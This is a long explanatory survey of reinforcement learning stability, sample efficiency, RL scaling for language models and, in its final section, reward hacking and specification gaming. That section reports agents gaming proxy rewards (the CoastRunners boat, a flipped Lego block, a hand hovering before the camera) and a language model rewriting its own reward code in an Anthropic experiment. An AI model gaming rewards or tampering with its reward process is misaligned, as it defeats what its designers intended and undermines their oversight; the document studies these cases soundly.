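
Zhang, Yao and colleagues disturbed training to test how easily different algorithms collapse. In one test, they multiplied the learning rate by ten for ten steps, 30% of the way through training. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PPO collapsed and did not recover. SAC and TD3, which had similar returns before the spike, remained stable.

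The replay buffer is one possible reason. The runs lasted one to three million steps and the buffer could hold a million transitions, so at the time of the spike it still contained everything SAC and TD3 had collected. But the three algorithms also differ in other ways, and the experiment did not test those differences separately.

PPO also did worse under constant action noise and after the reward scale changed, but SAC and TD3 were more sensitive to corrupted rewards. Agents often recovered from disturbances in the first 30% of training, but disturbances in the last 30% frequently caused permanent collapse.

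### When sampling and training software disagree

Language models have an extra source of instability. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them round numbers differently, so they compute slightly different token probabilities. Because of this training-inference mismatch, the answers come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained.

The mismatch is worse in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, for each token. A small rounding difference can send a token to different experts.

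The data can also be stale. To save time, engineers often split a large batch of answers into several parts and make one update with each, so the later updates use answers from an older version of the policy.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, separate the two problems by writing each token's importance ratio as a product:

ratio = (old policy in the training software / old policy in the sampling software) × (current policy / old policy, both in the training software)

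The first factor measures the mismatch and the second measures staleness. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, which is usually too noisy to use, so algorithms such as GRPO weight each token separately. This amounts to approximating the product as 1 plus the sum of the tokens' deviations from 1, which works only if the ratios stay close to 1. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.0001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.1. If each of 10,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the product is about 22,000 and the approximation is 11.

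Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested remedies on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. They trained it on 4,096 maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They deliberately made the mismatch large by generating answers in 8-bit precision and training in 16-bit.

A plain policy gradient that weighted each token by its importance ratio was the most stable method with one update per batch. Without this weighting, training soon collapsed and entropy dropped sharply. Dividing each answer's contribution by its length, as GRPO does, kept training stable but lowered performance.

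With two or more updates per batch, training needed clipping and routing replay as well as the correction. Routing replay makes the model use recorded experts during the update instead of choosing new ones. In the runs with two and four updates, removing either clipping or routing replay caused an early collapse. One version of routing replay reuses the experts that the training software chose for the old policy, and it worked better with two updates per batch. The other reuses the experts that the sampling software chose, and it worked better with four or eight. Both versions make training more stable but add some bias, because they change the policy being optimised. With one update per batch, reusing the sampling software's choices reduced the mismatch but didn't improve performance.

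### Where clipping has no effect

Clipping has no effect on the first update of each batch, because every probability ratio is still 1. It therefore has no effect on training that makes only one update per batch.

In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (November 2026), Zhang, Kim and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With two updates per batch, training was stable, and it stayed stable when they removed the importance-ratio correction but kept the clipping. It became unstable when they removed the clipping instead. With one update per batch, the reward rose, then collapsed within 800 steps. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 did not prevent this.

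This seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues, who found that one update per batch was stable and that the correction was essential, but the two studies corrected for different things. The ratio in the Countdown study compares two policies in the training software, so with one update per batch it equals 1 and cannot correct for differences between the training and sampling software. Zheng and colleagues' ratio includes those differences, and their training also collapsed when they removed the ratio. The software mismatch may therefore explain the Countdown collapse, although the studies also differ in model size, task and the exact form of the update.

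Zhang, Kim and colleagues propose instead that training is destabilised by answers to which the model already assigns a very high probability. Their method, LGPO, skips every answer whose average token probability is above about 0.86. Training with LGPO stayed stable with one update per batch. Discarding the same share of answers at random led to collapse within 100 steps, and skipping only the likely answers that had positive advantages also failed.

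They support this with a theorem showing that changing a probability p by δ produces a KL divergence of at least about δ²/(2p(1 − p)). For the same δ, this minimum is 250 times higher at p = 0.999 than at 0.5. But a fixed change in a logit moves a probability near 1 very little, so the theorem alone does not show that likely answers cause large changes in the policy. The researchers suggest that the Adam optimiser can still move these probabilities because it enlarges small gradients. The experiments with skipped answers are better evidence than the theorem, but they cover only small models.

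Clipping also fails to keep ratios within its range in ordinary PPO. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, measured the ratios while training a simulated humanoid and found that the largest ones consistently exceeded the limit. With well-tuned settings, the average KL divergence between successive policies still stayed small, so how far PPO moves the policy depends heavily on the learning rate and other optimiser settings.

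### Unlikely wrong answers in search agents

GRPO often collapses when it trains search agents, which are language models that look up documents before answering. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that four versions of Qwen2.5 trained this way, with three or seven billion parameters, all collapsed within 300 steps.

In the run they examined most closely, the model's probability of giving the correct answers stopped rising early on, although GRPO is meant to raise it. This probability fell slowly from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward kept rising. Then the probability fell sharply, the gradients grew very large and the reward collapsed. Entropy rose steeply before the collapse, so falling entropy does not reliably warn of every kind of collapse.

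One cause of collapse is that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a good search query, and training penalised that query along with the mistake that followed. Correct answers often began with a similar query, so the penalty made those answers less likely too.

Wrong answers with a low probability make this worse. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, which is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 1% and 0.01 for one with a probability of 99%. The importance ratio can increase the effect further. If the old policy gave a wrong token a probability of 0.0001 and the first updates on the batch happen to raise it to 0.01, the ratio is 100. PPO's minimum, which GRPO also uses, doesn't clip the ratio in this case, so the token's gradient gets 100 times the usual weight. Because all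 tokens share the model's parameters, the correction can also damage good answers. This lowers the model's confidence, so the next batch contains more unlikely answers.

Deng and colleagues added a penalty for tokens that become less likely in answers that were average or better. The penalty applies only when the model's whole action, such as a search query, has also become less likely. Training remained stable with a penalty weight of 0.2, but a weight of 0.01 only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the larger instruction-tuned model averaged 48.3% with the penalty, compared with 39.6% for the best GRPO checkpoint before the collapse.

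### The same settings with a different seed

Whether a policy collapses can depend on the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model twice with GRPO and a bonus for short correct answers, changing only the seed. After 400 steps, both runs solved about 88% of the test problems. After 1,200 steps, one solved 84.4% and the other 59.6%, so the average of 72% is far from both results.

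Variation between runs makes it hard to compare algorithms from only a few runs. Suppose training collapses in 30% of an algorithm's runs, and the algorithm scores 0 in those runs and 4,000 in the rest. If two teams each run it five times and report the average, their averages will differ by at least 1,600 about 30% of the time.

Real algorithms show the same problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings but different random seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves looked like those of two different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016, which would normally count as strong evidence of a real difference. There are 126 ways to split ten runs like this, and some will show a larger gap than others, but a researcher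 who runs two algorithms five times each sees only one such split. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) makes the same point with a chart of "Algo1" and "Algo2" on this task, then explains that their performance is the same.

More runs also reveal rare outcomes. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports 250 runs of DQN for each of many settings on small tasks. Many of the score distributions were skewed or had two peaks. With one step size on the Lunar Lander task, three runs would most likely have missed the long tail of bad results.

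### Code details behind PPO's advantage

Results also vary between implementations of the same algorithm. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings, and the average returns were 1,939, 834 and 205. Enlarging PPO's policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300 lowered its return on this task from 2,201 to −1,180. The ranking of algorithms can also change with the task. DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic method, scored four times as high as TRPO on HalfCheetah but about half as high on Hopper, a one-legged robot.

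Engstrom and colleagues tested how much of PPO's advantage over TRPO comes from its clipped objective. The standard PPO code contained nine details that the original paper barely mentioned or left out, such as scaling the rewards, normalising the observations and lowering the learning rate during training. They ran both algorithms with and without details like these, training at least 80 agents for each result.

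| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without clipping, with tuned details | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On Walker2d, standard PPO scored 501 points higher than plain TRPO, but PPO without its implementation details scored slightly lower than plain TRPO. On Humanoid, TRPO with those details scored highest. The details therefore account for most of PPO's apparent advantage on these tasks, although the choice of algorithm still made some difference.

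PPO without clipping also did nearly as well as standard PPO, whereas in Schulman and colleagues' original test, removing every limit on the update gave results worse than a random policy. Tuning probably explains much of this difference. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best settings for the unclipped version and found policy learning rates about five to eight times lower than those for standard PPO. A small learning rate also limits the size of each update.

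### How many runs are enough

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested how reliable published comparisons of algorithms are. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps of experience per game. They then repeatedly drew small samples from these runs, treating each sample as a separate study. Most earlier papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs and compared algorithms by their median score across games.

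These medians varied so much that a reliable comparison needed about 50 to 100 runs. Even with 100 runs, two copies of the same algorithm could differ by up to 20%. The algorithm DER may be better than a rival that had beaten it in published results. Another algorithm, CURL, had appeared better than DER partly because it was evaluated by its highest score during training instead of its score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result.

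Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games, at the full length of 200 million frames, take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend getting more information out of a few runs. They suggest reporting the interquartile mean, which one exceptional game cannot dominate and which varies less than the median, along with confidence intervals. They compute these intervals by resampling each game's runs at random many times and measuring how much the result changes. With only three runs, even these intervals are too narrow. Because the interquartile mean drops the worst scores, it can also obscure occasional collapses, so they recommend showing the full distribution of scores as well.

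Practice has improved in some areas. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations*, an October 2026 review, describes reporting averages and standard deviations over 5 to 20 runs as standard, but says reproducibility remains a significant concern because results depend on tuning and implementation details.

Training language models costs much more per run, and repeated runs seem to be rarer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a November 2026 guide to this kind of training, calculates how many runs each of two methods needs before a difference between them is convincing. The standard formula is

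n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, Δ is the true difference, and the two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the guide's measured σ of 5 percentage points, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. According to the guide, many published gains are about 2 points, and "almost nobody runs a hundred seeds." By the same formula, a comparison with five runs per method can reliably detect only gains of about 9 points or more.

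Both sources give impressions of current practice, not a count of published papers. The formula also depends on a good estimate of σ. If a method collapses in a third of its runs, there is about a 30% chance that none of three runs collapses, in which case the estimated σ would be far too small.

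## Why so much experience is needed

Researchers repeat so few training runs partly because each run needs so much experience. Sample efficiency is how well an algorithm performs after a given amount of experience. It is separate from compute, the amount of processing a run uses, and wall-clock time, how long the run takes. DQN trained on about 39 days of play per Atari game, but an emulator can run faster than a real console, and *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) reports that training took 9.5 days. An algorithm can be better on one measure and worse on another. PQN matched Rainbow about 50 times faster but needed somewhat more experience.

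The professional tester whose scores define human level on Atari practised each game for about two hours, and DQN needed roughly 460 times as much play. The most ambitious Atari projects later used 90 billion frames per game, or 47.6 years of play. According to *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), a person would need tens of thousands of years to play as much as AlphaGo or OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2. Some tasks need far less experience. For example, SAC trained a real robot to walk with two hours of practice. The comparison with people is also a little unfair, because the tester already knew what ladders, keys and skulls were.

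### Noise, discarded data and unclear credit

Much of the experience is needed to average out noise. Suppose one action in a game leads to a win 50% of the time and another 51%. Each game ends in a win or a loss, so a single result has a standard deviation of about 0.5. By the formula for comparing training runs, it takes about 39,000 games with each action to tell the two actions apart reliably. If the second action won 60% of the time, about 390 games with each would be enough.

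On-policy methods then discard the data they collect. Suppose a policy takes a winning action once in 10,000 episodes, and each success raises that action's probability by 20%, roughly the point where PPO's clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. The second success comes after about 8,300 more episodes and the third after another 6,900. The action becomes common only after about 60,000 episodes. An agent with a replay buffer could train on the first success many times.

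The difficulty of credit assignment is a separate reason training needs so much experience. Suppose an episode contains 100 yes-or-no choices, all made at random, and only one decides whether the agent wins. With a baseline of 0.5, each episode gives a gradient estimate of +0.25 or −0.25 for every choice. The estimate for the decisive choice always has the right sign, while the signs of the other 99 are random. Over n episodes, the useful part adds up to 0.25n and the random part to about 0.25√(99n), so the useful part takes 99 episodes to match the random part. With 10,000 choices, about as many as there are tokens in a long answer from a language model, it would take about 10,000 episodes.

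Comparing successes with failures reduces the problem. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) compares GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct answers. Suppose a useless step appears in two of four correct answers and in nine of twelve wrong ones. Rejection fine-tuning reinforces the step because it trains only on the correct answers, including the two that contain it. GRPO makes the step less likely because it is more common in the wrong answers. In the paper's experiments, rejection fine-tuning left the model with many more invalid steps than GRPO did.

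### Rewards the agent never finds

Better averaging does not help an agent that has never received a reward. If a reward comes only after 20 correct binary choices in a row, a random policy finds it about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576).

Montezuma's Revenge, where DQN scored zero, is the best-known example of such hard exploration. One remedy is a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching states the agent has rarely seen, such as 1/√N for a state seen N times. In the 20-choice task, the agent would then get a bonus for the first correct choice, and as that became familiar, the second would bring a larger bonus than the first.

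Atari screens rarely repeat exactly, so counting them directly does not work. Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead trains one network to copy the outputs of another whose random weights never change. The copy is poor on unfamiliar screens, so its error serves as the bonus. The method averaged about 8,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, above the usual human reference score of about 4,700. However, the agent now optimises the reward plus the bonus instead of the reward alone, and it can keep earning a bonus from unpredictable but irrelevant events.

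An agent may also find a promising place and then fail to get back to it. Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps an archive of the places it has reached, restores the emulator to one of them and explores at random from there. In the 20-choice task, each choice would take two tries on average, so the agent would need about 40 tries instead of a million. A second phase trains a policy to imitate the best routes and cope with random variation. Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge. Restoring a saved state requires a simulator, so a later version instead trained a policy to return to the archived places.

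These methods made hard games solvable, but agents still needed a lot of experience. Agent57, which also uses novelty bonuses, was the first agent to beat the human reference score on all 57 Atari games. It needed 78 billion frames per game, or about 41 years of play. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) cut this to 390 million frames, or about 75 days. Montezuma's Revenge was among the last games on which each agent reached the human score.

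### Replay, learned models and demonstrations

The simplest way to reduce the experience needed is to raise the replay ratio. DQN makes 0.25 updates per step of play, while BBF, the agent in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, makes 8 and relies on periodic resets to do so. BBF makes 800,000 updates over 100,000 steps, and DQN makes 12.5 million over 50 million steps (200 million frames). BBF uses 500 times less experience but makes only about 16 times fewer updates, and each update takes more computation because its network is much larger.

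Because enlarging the network was not enough on its own, BBF also uses weight decay and an extra training task of predicting its own future internal representations. It also changes the length of its target during training. After each reset, the target sums ten steps of reward before bootstrapping, and this number gradually falls to three. Schwarzer and colleagues found that this worked better than a fixed length of three or ten.

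A model-based method learns to predict what the environment will do and uses the predictions in place of some real experience. MuZero trains a network to predict rewards, values and good actions several steps ahead, and searches through possible action sequences before each move. EfficientZero is a version of MuZero designed for limited data. DreamerV3 instead trains its policy on sequences that its model generates.

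Learning the model and using it to search or generate sequences takes extra computation, and the model's errors accumulate with each step. If each predicted step is right 99% of the time, a 15-step sequence is entirely right 86% of the time and a 50-step sequence only 61%. A policy trained on such sequences may also learn to exploit the model's errors, much as an actor exploits a critic's overestimates.

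Demonstrations reduce the need for exploration. An agent that copies an expert with 90% accuracy at each step makes all 20 correct choices in 12% of its attempts, compared with one in a million for a random policy. But someone has to supply the demonstrations, and an agent that only imitates tends to stop improving near the demonstrator's level. AlphaGo began by imitating human games and then improved through self-play. Its successor AlphaZero skipped the imitation, which was possible because self-play games take little effort to generate.

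### Atari with two hours of play

The Atari 100k benchmark limits agents to 100,000 steps on each of 26 games, which is 400,000 frames or 111 minutes of play per game. Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues proposed it together with SimPLe, an agent that trained its policy inside a learned video model of each game.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that EfficientZero was the first agent to beat the human reference on both mean and median score across 26 games. Its mean was 1.90 and its median 1.16, where 1 is the human level. The paper gives about 0.7 and 0.4 for SPR, the previous best method. DQN, with 500 times more data, had a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96 on the same games. EfficientZero still scored below the human reference on 12 of them.

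| Agent | Year | Main way of saving data | Reported score (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 2021 | Learned model with tree search | Mean 1.90, median 1.16 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | Training on generated sequences | Mean 1.25, median 0.49 |
| BBF, 8 updates per step | 2023 | Heavy replay with resets | Interquartile mean above 1 |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | Training on generated sequences | Mean 1.57, median 0.71 |
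| MeanQ-BBF, 2 updates per step | 2026 | Replay with five networks | Interquartile mean 0.96 |

These scores are not directly comparable because they use different kinds of average. DreamerV3's mean is above human level while its median is half that, so a few very high scores account for much of its mean. BBF performed about as well as EfficientZero with at most a quarter of the computation, about six hours per game on one graphics processor. In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* named EfficientZero V2, which also uses tree search, as the best method on the benchmark.

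Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, November 2026) trained five BBF networks together and used the average of their estimates in the targets. At two updates per step, this raised the interquartile mean from BBF's 0.84 to 0.96 but took about eight times the GPU-hours. A single network of similar total size scored only 0.72 and took 14 times as much compute as BBF. The gain from using five networks was modest, and they did better than BBF on only 15 of the 26 games. Their score was also below what BBF had reached with eight updates per step, a setting the team did not have the compute to test with five networks.

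The benchmark leaves out games that need advanced exploration, so it mostly measures how well agents learn from rewards they can find. But one of its games, Freeway, gives a point only for crossing a whole road, which a random policy almost never does within the limit. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports Freeway scores of 0 for DreamerV3, 6.4 for DyMoDreamer and 30 for a human.

### Language models start from a better policy

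Pretraining helps a language model explore, as demonstrations help a game-playing agent, but exploration is still a problem for tasks that the pretrained model almost never solves. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only 0.6% of groups of 64 answers contain a success (1 − 0.9999⁶⁴ ≈ 0.0064), and with GRPO the model learns nothing from the other groups. When a group does contain one success, that answer's advantage is 7.9 and each wrong answer's is −0.13, so the correct answer gets much more weight. But the model needs about 157 groups on average to produce a success, and if entropy collapses first, it may never produce one.

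*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on programming puzzles in a new syntax, which the models could not have seen in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 128 attempts at every test problem. Training with GRPO made no progress when only fully correct programs were rewarded. The team then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed, which gave the model something to learn from. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs.

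Switching back to the strict reward from that point worked. The model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. A training curve that stays flat for hundreds of steps can therefore hide progress, though a run that will never succeed looks the same. This remedy also needs a task with useful partial scores, which a maths problem with a single final answer lacks.

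### What more compute buys

A language model generates its own experience, so for maths and programming problems the cost of more samples is mostly the cost of more compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 100,000 GPU-hours, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. To find out how returns grow with the amount of compute C, they spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and fitted the success rate with a curve that levels off:

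R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6 and B = 1, the success rate is 0.4 at C_mid. Ten times as much compute raises it to 0.56, and a hundred times as much raises it to only 0.60.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the next 50,000. Most details of the training method changed how fast a run approached its performance ceiling, but the choice of loss changed the ceiling. Some methods that did better with little compute ended up worse with more. Computing the last layer in 32-bit precision, which reduces the mismatch between the software used for sampling and for training, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

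Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how pretraining affects these returns. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on human chess games and then on chess puzzles with GRPO. Within the range they tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added the same amount to the success rate, and this amount was larger for models pretrained on more games. Models with a lower pretraining loss also did better after reinforcement learning, and a smaller experiment with maths showed the same pattern.

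For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. With a small budget, a better starting policy helped more than extra practice.

A fixed gain per tenfold increase cannot continue forever, since a success rate cannot exceed 100%. The two formulas nearly match in the middle of the curve and differ only later. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs and then trained to step 350, almost twice the compute. A model trained only on maths followed the straight line more closely, while one trained on maths and code levelled off. Predictions were reliable on maths benchmarks but less so on coding and planning, so a fitted curve may not transfer to tasks outside the training data.

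Similar patterns may exist outside language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best network size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model anything new or only makes it use existing abilities more often. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while the trained model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model scores 50% at every k, and the pretrained model's score rises from 5% at pass@1 to 99.9% at pass@128.

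*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. This held across several model families and in maths, coding and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, the pretrained version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of this, because the team read the pretrained model's correct answers to 25 hard problems and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

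Later results support part of this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school maths problems that a small model solved only after training, and found that the original model could solve all of them when given 64 attempts at each. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a pretrained model answer AIME problems, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, which had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

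That experiment also counts against the idea that training merely sharpens the model's existing preferences. Using the pretrained model's top choice at the same points recovered only about half the gain. A method that samples more heavily from the pretrained model's most likely answers gave no consistent improvement on AIME.

The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that researchers designed to be too hard for the model before reinforcement learning. On Sun and colleagues' puzzles, success rose from zero in 128 attempts to nearly 100%. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small model on simple rules for rewriting strings, then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for its output limit. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. After GRPO, it solved such problems within 16 attempts by combining several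 rules into one valid step.

A repeat of the test used a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that simplifies logic circuits. On four levels of problems too long for ordinary solutions, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems per level within 16 attempts, whereas its starting version rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly applied one shortcut that it had not been shown or required to use in training.

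A model may have an ability even if it fails in all 1,024 attempts, since a true success rate of up to about 0.3% could produce that result. Wider coverage after training also doesn't prove that training created a new strategy. A strategy that a model uses once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,024. If training raises its frequency to 1%, it will almost certainly appear, even though the model already used it occasionally before training. Cheng and colleagues proved in a simplified setting that changing the frequencies of existing strategies can either widen or narrow coverage.

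Their experiments found both. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on maths usually did better than the original model on maths benchmarks when given one attempt per question, but worse when given 1,024. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, it improved from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. It used fewer strategies per question than the original model, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, training reinforced moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but also strengthened some wrong ones.

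Most of the conflict between these studies therefore seems to come from their choice of tasks. Where the pretrained model already succeeds fairly often, training mainly makes success more reliable and can narrow the range of problems it solves. Where success is extremely rare, training can make it common if the model has suitable component skills to build on and the reward gives it a way to start. Abdulsalam and colleagues tested the first of these two conditions by varying the pretraining data. When the data contained few runs of consecutive simplifying steps, the model never reliably learned to combine steps, even when it had seen just as many simplifying steps in total.

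## Reward hacking and specification gaming: definitions, classic cases and theory

Diverging values, lost plasticity and policy collapse all stop an agent from earning a high reward. An agent can also earn a high reward while doing something its designers did not want, because the reward they wrote differs from what they intended.

One of the best-known cases comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players score by hitting targets along the route, with no direct reward for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained with the game's score as the reward. The team assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other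 boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

### Four terms

The reward that a program computes during training is a proxy for the true reward, meaning what the designers want. Reward hacking is gaining a high proxy reward in training through behaviour the designers did not intend. If an agent steering a boat crashes and scores nothing, it has failed to learn, so this is not reward hacking.

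Specification gaming is a broader category than reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The objective need not be a training reward. For example, a student might copy someone else's homework to get a good mark without learning the material. Usage varies, and Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note that some writers reserve "reward hacking" for training while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation, even after training.

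Reward tampering means changing the process that computes the reward. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) compares it to an employee who hacks the payroll system to add a zero to their salary. In that experiment, a language model trained on milder forms of cheating rewrote its own reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, although its training had never directly rewarded this. A model without that earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials. The setup was artificial, because Anthropic deliberately rewarded dishonesty and told the model that it was in training.

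In goal misgeneralisation, the training reward is correct, but the agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training and differs from it in new situations. The unwanted behaviour therefore gets a low reward, whereas in reward hacking it gets a high one.

### Blocks, hands and simulator bugs

In a task that Krakovna and colleagues describe, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Suppose both blocks are 3 cm tall. The bottom face is at 0 cm when the red block stands upright on the table, and at 3 cm when it sits on the blue block or lies upside down on the table. The agent flipped the block over, which is much easier than stacking it. A better reward would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top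 of the blue block.

Rewards based on human judgement can also be exploited. Researchers trained another robot hand to grasp an object, using a reward model fitted to people's judgements. The hand instead learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it.

Other agents exploit errors in a simulator. A simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A comment on *Specification gaming examples in AI* quotes the case of an agent trained inside a learned model of a video game. The agent found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from ever shooting a fireball, which would not work in the real game. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a designer's false assumption, and that such assumptions can fail outside simulators too. For example, a program that optimises real traffic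 might find a security hole in the routing software.

An unexpected solution can also be a good one. AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol surprised expert players and was pivotal in the game. Krakovna and colleagues place it at one end of a spectrum and the flipped block at the other, and say that nobody has an objective way to separate the two kinds of solution. Even the flipped block is a good sign to someone testing whether an algorithm can maximise a given reward.

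By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming from earlier lists and from contributors. The examples occur with both hand-written and learned rewards, in games and robotics, and in evolutionary algorithms as well as reinforcement learning. The list can't be used to estimate how often specification gaming occurs, because nobody counted the training runs. Submissions rose after the list attracted attention, so its growth partly reflects publicity. It also includes only clear hacks that someone noticed.

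### Paying for progress and the bicycle that circled

CoastRunners' targets work like a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps toward a goal. Shaping is useful when the real reward is rare, as in Montezuma's Revenge, but it can change which behaviour is best.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, gaining reward as it approached the goal and losing none as it moved away.

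Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce this to a line of four states with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, a designer might add 3 for every move to the right, and might also subtract 3 for every move to the left.

| Shaping | Move right | Move left | Right, then left |
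|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| +3 for right | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| +3 for right, −3 for left | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the one-sided bonus, each loop earns 1 and the agent can repeat it forever. Without discounting, the agent always gains by taking one more loop before going to the goal. With discounting, the better choice depends on γ. Starting from the left-hand end, looping forever is worth about 51 with γ = 0.99, compared with 103 for riding straight to the goal. With γ = 0.999, looping is worth about 501 and riding to the goal 106.

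The two-sided version is an example of potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function Φ that gives each state a number, such as its closeness to the goal, and adds this bonus to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the agent visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the bonuses is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

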